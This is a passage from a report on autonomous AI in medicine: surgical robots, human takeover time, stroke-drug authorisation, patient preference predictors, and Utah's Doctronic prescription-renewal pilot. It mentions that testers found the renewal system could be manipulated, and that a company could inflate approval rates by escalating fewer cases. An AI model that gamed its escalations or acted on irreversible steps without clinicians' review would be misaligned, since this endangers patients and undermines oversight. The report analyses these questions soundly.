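The robot had learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people doing the same steps on other pig gallbladders, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. Every three seconds, one model processed recent camera images and generated an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. Another model turned the instruction into movements. If something had gone wrong, the first model generated a correction instead, such as to move the right arm to the right.

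The software corrected the robot's mistakes itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In examples on the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the robot tried to grab the gallbladder and missed, and started clipping both tubes together instead of one. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, and could have overridden the robot by voice or touchscreen.

ZME Science puts the robot at level 4, but Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy". The narrower claim fits better because the robot did one part of an operation and didn't have to cope with bleeding or breathing. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

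The corrections worked because the mistakes were recoverable. The first model chose the right kind of correction only 70% of the time, but after a missed grab it could try again three seconds later. Trying again would not repair a main bile duct that the scissors had cut by mistake.

### Live animals in 2026

Researchers have since tested similar software in living animals. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) describes a robot that grasped and stretched the bowel of live pigs while a person held another instrument. These movements are mostly reversible, because the robot can let go.

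Burning through tissue can't be undone. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot removed the appendix of live rabbits using an electrically heated instrument. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to tell the software which phase to perform, and could take back control at any moment. The software completed the task in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm because of its position at the handover, before the software had moved anything.

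### Can a watching surgeon take over in time?

A surgeon supervising a robot can prevent an injury only if she has time to recognise the mistake and stop the robot before the damage is done. Suppose the robot's scissors start to close on the wrong duct, and the mistake becomes visible one second before the cut. If she needs two seconds to recognise it and press a button, she can't prevent the injury, however closely she watches.

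In the three successful rabbit operations, the software was in control for 15 to 34 seconds and fired the heated instrument for a total of three to five seconds. A surgeon who saw it firing in the wrong place would have had very little time to stop it before it burned something, so the right to take control "at any moment" is much more useful while the instrument is approaching the tissue than while it is burning it.

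The people who most need to intervene may also be the least prepared to do it. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, software moved the camera during operations by two surgeons. The surgeon with 27 years' experience never had to correct the view by hand, while the one with five years' did so four times. Two surgeons are too few to prove a pattern, but it makes sense that software trained on experts would fit an expert's habits better.

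For most operations, stopping the robot before the dangerous step is safer than relying on someone to react quickly. The gallbladder robot already paused while a person changed its tools. During the pause before the scissors go in, a surgeon could check the duct and approve the cut. A planned gallbladder removal can wait ten seconds, so the robot doesn't need standing authorisation for anything irreversible.

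Even when sudden bleeding leaves less time, the robot doesn't need to make the hardest decisions. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that during complications the robot could take over simple tasks, such as suctioning blood, so that the surgeon could concentrate on the rest.

### Stroke: when both choices can do permanent harm

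Doctors can do permanent harm by giving a stroke patient the clot-dissolving drug or by withholding it. The drug can cause a fatal bleed, especially in someone who is already bleeding or takes a blood thinner, but delay lets more brain tissue die. Unlike the defibrillator, an agent deciding whether to give this drug wouldn't have an obviously safer way to err.

Suppose an agent recommends the drug for 100 patients and is wrong about five of them. Each minute of delay for a patient who needs the drug counts as one unit of harm, and each wrong dose counts as 400. A doctor who reviews a case before treatment catches 70% of the wrong recommendations and never rejects a correct one. These numbers are invented to show how the possible rules differ.

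| Rule | Harm if the doctor answers in 5 minutes | Harm if she answers in 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the doctor | 1,075 | 3,450 |
| Act after 10 minutes unless she stops it | 1,075 | 2,950 |
| Act at once for everyone | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Act at once for the 60 clearest patients, and wait for the doctor for the rest | 861 | 1,743 |

When the doctor is slow to answer, "act unless stopped" does worse than acting at once, because every patient waits ten minutes for a veto that comes too late. The rule is most useful when the doctor usually answers quickly but occasionally doesn't. If she answers in five minutes nine times out of ten, and in 30 minutes otherwise, the rule causes about 1,260 units of harm, compared with about 1,310 for always waiting for her answer and 2,000 for always acting at once.

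The last row, standing authorisation with a narrow trigger, assumes that the agent is wrong about only 0.5% of the 60 patients it treats immediately. If it is wrong about 3% of them, while its errors across all 100 patients stay at about five, the harm with a quick doctor rises from 861 to 1,288, and waiting is better.

The same reasoning gives the longest delay worth accepting for a doctor's review. As before, *e* is the agent's error rate, *d* the chance that the doctor catches an error and *H* the harm of a wrong act, here a wrong dose. The harm of each minute's delay is *c*. Waiting is better only if the delay in minutes is shorter than

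edH / ((1 − e)c)

With an error rate of 5%, this is about 15 minutes. With 0.5%, it is about a minute and a half.

Hospitals can often shorten the delay instead of taking the decision away from the doctor. An agent could call a specialist as soon as the ambulance crew suspects a stroke, and she could read the history while the patient is in the scanner. Her approval might then add only a minute. The case for letting the agent act alone is strongest where no specialist can answer in time, but staff there may also be least able to treat a bleed if the agent is wrong.

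A defibrillator measures the rhythm it treats, but an AI agent treating a stroke would depend on other people to tell it when the symptoms began and whether the patient takes a blood thinner. A husband may guess the time, and the drug list may be a year old. A narrow trigger would have to exclude anyone for whom these facts were uncertain, which would rule out many patients because people often wake up with symptoms or arrive alone.

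Doctors can also remove some clots by passing a thin tube through the arteries to the brain. Yang, Kang and colleagues propose placing robots for this in local hospitals, with a specialist supervising remotely. The software would propose a plan for part of the procedure, the specialist would approve it, and the robot would carry it out, pausing if it detected a fault. The team would first automate steering the tube, the hardest part, while local staff could open the artery and perhaps remove the clot with the specialist's guidance. Robotic clot removal is still at an early stage, but the proposal shows that even in an emergency, there can be time to approve a plan when there isn't time to approve every movement.

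### When is permission in advance defensible?

Standing authorisation should cover only conditions that the machine can check reliably, such as "a heart rate above 200 for 12 seconds". A condition like "a patient who would benefit from the drug" leaves the clinical judgement to the machine. The authorisation should also include instructions for when information is missing or contradictory. If this happens during a stroke, the agent should call a doctor at once rather than do nothing.

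The hospital also needs to know how often the agent acts wrongly under those exact conditions, and how often it fails to act when it should. To support a claim that the agent is wrong about fewer than 0.5% of clear-cut stroke patients, the hospital would need about 600 such cases without an error. If it treats 300 stroke patients a year and 60% are clear-cut, collecting those cases would take more than three years, unless several hospitals pooled their results.

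Consent is harder to obtain from a stroke patient than from someone receiving a defibrillator. The person getting the implant can discuss the chance of a wrong shock at an appointment beforehand and change their mind later. A person having a stroke may be unable to speak and has probably never heard of the agent. Doctors could ask people at high risk in advance, but for most patients, only the hospital would have given the agent permission to act. Doctors already treat unconscious patients without asking them, so the lack of consent doesn't rule out this permission, but the hospital needs stronger evidence that it serves patients.

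Someone must also review what the machine did and be able to change its settings. In Frodi and colleagues' study, clinicians reprogrammed the device for 15 of 26 patients after a first inappropriate shock and for 50 of 183 patients after an appropriate one, so review can be useful even when the machine acted correctly. A doctor should review every dose a stroke agent gives the same day, along with the patients it didn't treat. The hospital should decide in advance how many wrong doses would suspend the agent's permission, because after a run of successes staff will be tempted to explain away each wrong dose.

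## What must the patient decide, and who decides for a patient who cannot?

A stroke may leave no time to ask the patient anything, but clinicians can delay most irreversible treatments until she answers. The clinician judges whether a treatment is medically sound, and the patient judges whether its likely benefit is worth what she would have to endure or give up. Patients who are unconscious or severely confused can't make that judgement, so someone else must decide for them. Researchers are building software to predict what these patients would have chosen.

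### What consent adds to a clinician's approval

A patient gives informed consent when she freely agrees to a treatment and understands it, its risks and the alternatives. As the example of the infected foot showed, a surgeon can't tell from the odds alone how much risk a patient should accept to keep a foot, because two patients with the same odds can need different treatments.

The patient and the surgeon can each stop an amputation. The patient can refuse one that every surgeon recommends, and the surgeon can refuse to remove a foot that she expects to heal, even if the patient asks her to. An agent therefore needs permission from both of them.

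The patient's part in the decision is worth little if the agent has steered his answer. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, by Yu, He and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with advanced cancer patients in an emergency department. The trial tests whether a language model's advice is at least as good as a clinician's at changing patients' preferences about resuscitation. But a bigger change isn't necessarily a better one. A woman who wanted resuscitation and now refuses it may have understood her illness for the first time, or she may have deferred to advice that sounded confident.

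Hospitals can test whether an agent's advice responds to what patients care about. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a method for doing this and applies it to four language models. The researchers added a patient's preference to a clinical case, such as a statement that quality of life matters more to her than length of life, and also ran the case without one. If an agent recommends the same aggressive treatment whatever the patient says, she can't tell from its recommendation whether the treatment is worth it to her.

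### What should patients hear about the agent?

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, propose that when a system makes a diagnosis without a clinician's review, patients should at least be told, in their own language, that a computer system analysed their data, that it relies on patterns learned from data, and that they can ask a human to review the result. They think a spoken explanation from a health worker or a short notice on a phone would work better than a long consent form.

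An agent that prepares options for a surgeon is harder for the patient to notice. He hears the options from the surgeon and assumes she thought of them. Before an irreversible step, she should tell him whether software drew up or ranked the options, what she checked herself and whether she disagreed with any of it. She needn't tell him that software booked the room. A useful test is whether the information would give him a reason to ask another question. For example, if he learns that the agent had no records from his previous hospital, he might mention the artery operation he had there.

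### Can a patient insist on a human, or on the agent?

Most people seem to want a doctor involved. In the West Health-Gallup poll described earlier, few American adults wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review.

Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the UK for their views on medical AI in late 2024, using interviews or long questionnaires. They sought out people whom it might serve badly, and 17 belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. The participants were cautiously optimistic, but all of them worried about harms, such as a loss of autonomy or a lower standard of care. They held regulators mainly responsible for preventing such harms. With so few participants, the study can identify concerns but not measure how common they are.

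A patient's claim to a human's attention is strongest before an irreversible step, because a later review can't restore her old options. Such steps are also rare enough that a hospital can spare the staff time. For a routine booking, the hospital could reasonably make her wait longer for a human. A later section covers what the law guarantees.

Some patients will trust the agent more than the surgeon, and the studies in which AI alone outscored doctors give them some reason to. Such a patient should be able to see the agent's recommendation, since it is relevant to her decision, and hear why the surgeon disagrees. She can't require the surgeon to follow the recommendation, just as she couldn't require the surgeon to follow another doctor's opinion, but she could look for a surgeon who agrees with the agent.

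### Human review where clinicians are few

Brown and Yamoah want every autonomous diagnostic system to let a patient or clinician call for human review before anyone acts on the result. They would make this a condition of deployment, however accurate the system is, and have it checked when a health system buys the software.

Brown and Yamoah base their argument on three cases. In Tanzania, software designed for sites where nobody is trained to read chest X-rays screens them for tuberculosis. In Zambia, software checks for tuberculosis and for eye damage from diabetes. In Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones ask about symptoms and advise people whether to seek care. Brown and Yamoah argue that patients in all three countries are not guaranteed to learn about the AI or get a human review. They relied on published studies and policy documents rather than interviews with patients, and they call their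 principles hypotheses.

Review on request needs far fewer clinicians than review of everything, so these programmes may still be able to offer it even if they use software because they don't have enough clinicians. Suppose a programme takes 1,000 X-rays a week and a radiologist in a distant city needs two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 33 hours. If 5% of patients asked for a review, reading theirs would take an hour and 40 minutes.

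A more serious problem is that the patients who most need a review may not ask for one. Patients who are told they may have tuberculosis have a reason to want a second look, but a woman who has the disease and is told that her X-ray is clear does not, and she may go home untreated and infect her family. The programme would therefore also have to review some cases without being asked, such as X-rays read as clear from people who have coughed for weeks.

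Requiring review before any action could also delay useful steps. If the software flags an X-ray, staff can collect a sputum sample the same day, since the test does little harm if the software is wrong. The review can wait until someone proposes months of treatment.

### How well do surrogates know the patient?

Some patients who can't decide have left an advance directive, a record of the treatments they would accept or refuse. Most people never write one, and a directive may not cover what happens. In either case, a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to decide. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows what that is, the surrogate should usually choose what would be best for the patient.

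Researchers test surrogates by asking people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in imaginary situations, and asking their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Another review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%.

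High scores can be misleading too. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates for 200 patients predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke or no treatment. They were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

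Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand may not make surrogates much more accurate. The review of 16 studies found no significant improvement when patients had discussed their wishes with the surrogate or had chosen the surrogate themselves. The dementia review, however, lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with higher accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) reports that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a surrogate who perfectly remembers last year's conversation can still be wrong.

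Many surrogates aren't trying to predict the patient's choice. In one study of mainly white, educated American women, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on their preferences. Some patients may want this. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred to have their surrogates decide. The 95% confidence interval was wide (17% to 90%) because one study reported 2% and the others all reported more than 57%.

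### Predicting a patient's wishes from data

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

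Critics objected that such a prediction isn't based on the patient's own values or reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on texts from or about the patient. These could include emails, health records, questionnaire answers and recorded conversations with doctors.

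In one example, the heart of S, a 26-year-old woman, stops at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. A statistical predictor might estimate that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while a personalised one might detect signs in her own writing that she would want it.

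*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Earp's team has not yet finished a prototype. The closest test came from two of the team's critics, Starke and Jox, who had doubted that a language model could reflect an individual's views but helped build a predictor using other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three versions of the model did better than the participants' partners. As the stroke study shows, though, we can't tell how good that accuracy is without knowing how often the most common answer would have been right.

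In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a language model more directly. Fifteen people aged 40 or over told a system based on GPT-4o their preferences, then considered whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the system 86.7% of the time. But they had stated their preferences in the same session, whereas an unconscious patient's latest statement may be years old.

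Earp and colleagues also cite a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and matched their survey answers with about 85% accuracy. That figure is the simulations' match rate divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for instance, the simulations would have matched 68%, no better than surrogates do on medical questions.

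Other results are less encouraging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 examples of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small model trained on the same examples was right about 82% of the time when people had to choose one patient, so the examples contained useful information that the language models didn't use. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated people gave fewer extreme answers about trust in healthcare than the people they represented. If the same happens with treatment preferences, predictions would be least accurate for patients with unusual wishes, who most need someone who knows them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that language models could imitate some stages of people's moral reasoning about healthcare but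 systematically differed from them on consequential decisions.

### Should a prediction be evidence, or should it decide?

Even a predictor no better than a surrogate could be useful as a second opinion. Suppose a surrogate is right 68% of the time, a predictor is right 70.6% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, they will agree in about 57% of cases, and when they agree they will be right 84% of the time. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only 53% of the time, so disagreement is a reason to look for more evidence rather than follow the software. Agreement is less reassuring if both tend to misjudge the same unusual patients.

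A prediction could help most when a patient has no surrogate. Six of Sim's 15 participants couldn't name anyone they would trust with the role. Earp and colleagues also think a prediction could relieve relatives who feel solely responsible for a death, and expose relatives' mixed motives. Their co-author, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, says in an article by Kusterbeck that loving relatives may keep a patient alive against her wishes, while relatives who expect an inheritance may let her die against her wishes.

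In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if S once wrote about tube feeding, her family can read it in context without a simulation of her. If she never wrote anything relevant, the personalised predictor will rely on what people like her tend to want but present it as her own view. Earp and colleagues reply that a model could give reasons, such as an email from 1990 in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. But that example supports Marchegiani's argument, because once someone has found the email, the family can judge it for themselves. Software that searched S's papers and showed relatives the relevant passages, with dates, would provide most of the benefit with less risk of inventing a view she never held.

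The dilemma is weaker when the evidence consists of hundreds of small remarks that no relative could weigh together. A model might detect a pattern in them, but nobody could easily check its conclusion. People also present themselves selectively online. Earp and colleagues answer that people do the same in advance directives, and that patients should choose which of their data a predictor may use.

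Some philosophers object that respecting a person's autonomy means more than giving her what she would probably have picked. This is a good objection to letting a predictor decide, but a weaker one to using its prediction as evidence, since a surrogate who wants to respect her also needs to know what she preferred. Even then, "what she would have chosen" is ambiguous. A woman who was terrified of needles might have refused an injection she knew she needed. Earp and colleagues think a predictor should follow her deeper values rather than her fear, but someone has to decide which of her past choices expressed those values and which expressed fear.

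Relatives may find a numerical prediction hard to resist, as physicians did when convincing citations misled them, and might feel that they had to prove the software wrong. Earp and colleagues would make its use optional unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and would leave surrogates and clinicians responsible for the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of such tools but thought surrogates should control how decisions are made. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Patients may see this differently, since earlier research found that most prefer the method that best predicts their wishes to the one that is easiest on their family. A hospital could ask patients which they prefer while they can still answer.

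Bias is another reason not to let the software decide. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A model trained on such records couldn't distinguish a patient who wanted resuscitation from one who distrusted the doctor raising the subject.

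### Withdrawing life support after a brain injury

When a patient is unconscious after a severe brain injury, her family and doctors have to consider whether she will recover and whether she would want to live with the result. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* cites a study of several hospitals in which 70% of deaths after severe head injury followed the withdrawal of life support. The share ranged from 45% to 87% across the hospitals.

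Even when a model correctly predicts a patient's wishes, an error about her chance of recovery can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose she once said she would refuse treatment if she had less than a 25% chance of regaining her mental abilities. A preference predictor might predict this preference correctly. But if another model puts her chance at 15% when it is really 35%, the family will withdraw treatment she would have wanted.

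Nobody may ever discover that a prediction of death was wrong, because the prediction can lead doctors to withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. The table illustrates this with 100 imaginary patients for whom a model predicts no recovery, although 20 would recover with continued treatment. Staff withdraw life support from 90 of the 100, without knowing which ones would recover.

| Treatment | Patients | Would recover if treated | Do recover |
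| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawn | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| Continued | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 2 |

The hospital's records will show that the model was wrong about two patients, when it was wrong about 20. In general, if a share *p* of these patients would recover with treatment, and staff withdraw it from a share *w*, the apparent error rate is

p(1 − w)

The more closely doctors follow the model, the more accurate it looks. If they always follow it, it will never appear wrong, whatever the value of *p*. After an amputation, the records leave open whether the foot would have healed, but here they seem to confirm the prediction. If developers then train a new model on these records, it will predict that only 2% of such patients recover, and doctors will have even less reason to continue treatment.

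Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *The impact of age and intensity of treatment* cites a study of 1,400 patients with severe head injuries, which used a mathematical model to estimate that some of those who died after withdrawal might have survived and regained some independence. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026) cites another study, in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. It also mentions patients who recovered well after staff had delayed withdrawal to allow for organ donation.

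The evidence after cardiac arrest is more reassuring. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes doctors who combined several kinds of test and usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients with poor results stayed on treatment, and none made an unexpected late recovery. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study in which doctors made no false predictions of a poor outcome when two kinds of test agreed. But in the paper's own hospital data, staff limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose outlook was still unclear.

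Waiting therefore makes the outlook clearer and gives doctors a chance to find out that a prediction was wrong. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends delaying decisions to withdraw life support for at least 72 hours because early predictions are so uncertain. An agent that recommends withdrawal on the first day should have to show what would be lost by waiting until the fourth day.

Developers should also stop counting a death after treatment is withdrawn as a correct prediction. They could record the outcome as unknown and report the number of such cases. Comparing similar patients at hospitals that withdraw treatment more and less often would help estimate how many might have recovered, though the hospitals may differ in other ways. Staff should record whether they withdrew treatment because they expected no recovery or because the patient would have refused it anyway.

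Predictions of a patient's wishes are even harder to check. If the software wrongly concludes that S would refuse tube feeding, she will die and can't object. If she unexpectedly recovered, she might say she was glad to be alive, but Earp and colleagues point out that the illness could have changed her mind. Researchers can test a predictor on people who can still answer, but not on the decision S's family would use it for.

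## What has Utah learned from letting an AI renew prescriptions?

Renewing a prescription is a much easier decision to hand to an AI agent than withdrawing life support. The patient has often taken the drug for months and can usually stop it, and a doctor can check the agent's answer. In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renews prescriptions for $4 each. The plan is to reduce doctors' review in stages. At first a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and by the end doctors see only a monthly sample and the cases the system escalates.

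Physicians approved every renewal for at least the first six months of the pilot, though news reports often described it as prescribing without a doctor. Most of the results so far are therefore about an AI agent whose renewals needed a physician's approval.

### How a renewal works

State law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, so the pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that temporarily waives certain rules so that a company can test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's rules. Although it is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025.

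The patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and looks in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days.

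The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also excludes injections and short courses of antibiotics. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

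The state later removed butalbital and flecainide from the original list of 192 entries, leaving 190. It hasn't published its reasons, but they are easy to guess. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, can be addictive, and the state had said the AI wouldn't handle addictive substances. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

### Three phases

| Phase | Renewals covered | What physicians do |
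| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 in each group of medicines | Approve each one before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Review each one after it has gone |
| Three | All later ones | Review 5–10% each month, and handle escalated cases |

Physicians must approve each renewal in advance during phase one, and after that they oversee the AI without prior approval. Under the signed agreement, the threshold for leaving phase one was 250 patients across the whole service. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to phase two. This is an improvement, because under the old rule blood pressure renewals alone could have let the AI renew antidepressants and blood thinners without a physician's prior approval.

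Before each move, Doctronic must report how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The signed agreement lists these measures but sets no required level for any of them. A company could raise its approval rate by escalating fewer cases, though the office says it writes its agreements so that nobody benefits from doing this.

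Phase one is the latest phase that public accounts clearly confirm. In April the state said the pilot was still in phase one. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, described physicians reviewing every renewal, with the company expecting to switch to full automation soon. In October the office explained how a group of medicines would advance but didn't mention any that had. The pilot's 12-month term also ended that month, and continuing it required a new decision. The office didn't mention an extension in its October answers, but an article in mid-November still described the service as open to patients.

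### What the numbers show

The state released its first detailed results in May 2026, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises them. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the escalations. The table shows these figures per 100 requests.

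| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician didn't agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information, such as a laboratory result) |
| Escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 (thought the AI was too cautious) |
| Total | 84.8 | 15.2 |

The 91% therefore covers only the renewals the AI recommended. If escalations count too, physicians agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions. The 6.5 matter more for safety, because in phase three most of those patients would get the drug without the missing information.

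Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a newsletter article. The company's figure may cover different months from the state's 91%, or the company may define agreement differently. The state counts a physician who wanted a laboratory result before renewing as not agreeing. If Doctronic counted two-thirds of those cases as agreement, perhaps because the physician renewed the drug once the result arrived, 91% would become 97%. Without the company's definition, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

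In its application, Doctronic cited a still higher figure, 99.2%, from a study co-written by its two founders. The study compared the AI's treatment plans with clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

None of these percentages measures how often the AI was right. The physicians in the state's data judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. They may also have deferred to the AI, as physicians did in the experiments with wrong advice. In a better test, a second physician would review some patients' full records and interview them before seeing the AI's recommendation.

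Later records make the service look less automatic. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the radio station KUER published the findings on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. At May's rate, it would have recommended renewal for about 1,670. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. Some patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or given up halfway.

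Whether the service improves access depends partly on what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests. Patients who saw a physician the same afternoon lost little, but any who gave up may have gone without their tablets.

The records also show 13 renewals with safety concerns, where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. We can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many renewals they reviewed. Thirteen would be about 2% of 600 renewals, but 6.5% of 200. In phase one, a physician can stop such a renewal before the patient gets the drug. In phase three, the monthly sample would include only about one of the 13, and by then the patient could already be taking the drug.

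Utah is now checking Doctronic's results through ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside security testers found that people might be able to manipulate the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

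The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases. It had heard anecdotally that patients liked getting an immediate answer at any hour and in several languages.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was running. On 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wrote that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions. Without this, they warned, a patient could stay on an outdated drug for years.

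The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal. Officials added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that such letters should come out of public meetings, but they invited it to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

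This is a good defence of phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection. The board wanted a clinician to reassess the patient at each renewal, and the later phases are designed to test whether patients need that. If the pilot is safe because a physician approves everything, its safety so far is no evidence that it would be safe without the physician.

The board's complaint about being left out led Utah to give doctors a larger part in how it approves pilots, though not to pause this one. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals, and outside evaluators approved by the office will also vet new ones.

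### Is a renewal as reversible as the design assumes?

The office says it is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. Much of Doctronic's drug list fits that rule. It includes vitamin C, melatonin and hay fever tablets, and Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, considers most of the drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

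But the list also includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and clopidogrel and ticagrelor, which stop platelets from clumping. All four carry a risk of irreversible bleeding. Warfarin isn't on the list, presumably because patients taking it need regular blood tests. Apixaban doesn't require those tests, but the right dose depends partly on kidney function, which can decline a lot before a patient feels ill.

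Suppose an 81-year-old woman asks Doctronic to renew her apixaban. The agreement requires the chatbot to ask whether she has had the appropriate blood tests, and she truthfully says that she had one in the spring. She doesn't know that it showed failing kidneys, because the clinic never called her. None of her answers would trigger an escalation, so the chatbot renews her old dose for 90 days.

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues raised this problem in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. As Nonalgorithmic reports, they found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The list includes other drugs that require blood tests, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure.

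The May results suggest that physicians notice some of these gaps. When they didn't agree with a recommended renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. So the AI by itself may be unable to do one of the checks that physicians add in phase one.

The legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, with Ravi Parikh of Emory University, made a related criticism in the New England Journal of Medicine. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke says patients' health changes constantly and that including drugs with individualised doses would be dangerous. She also questions whether federal law allows the pilot, which the next section discusses. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months.

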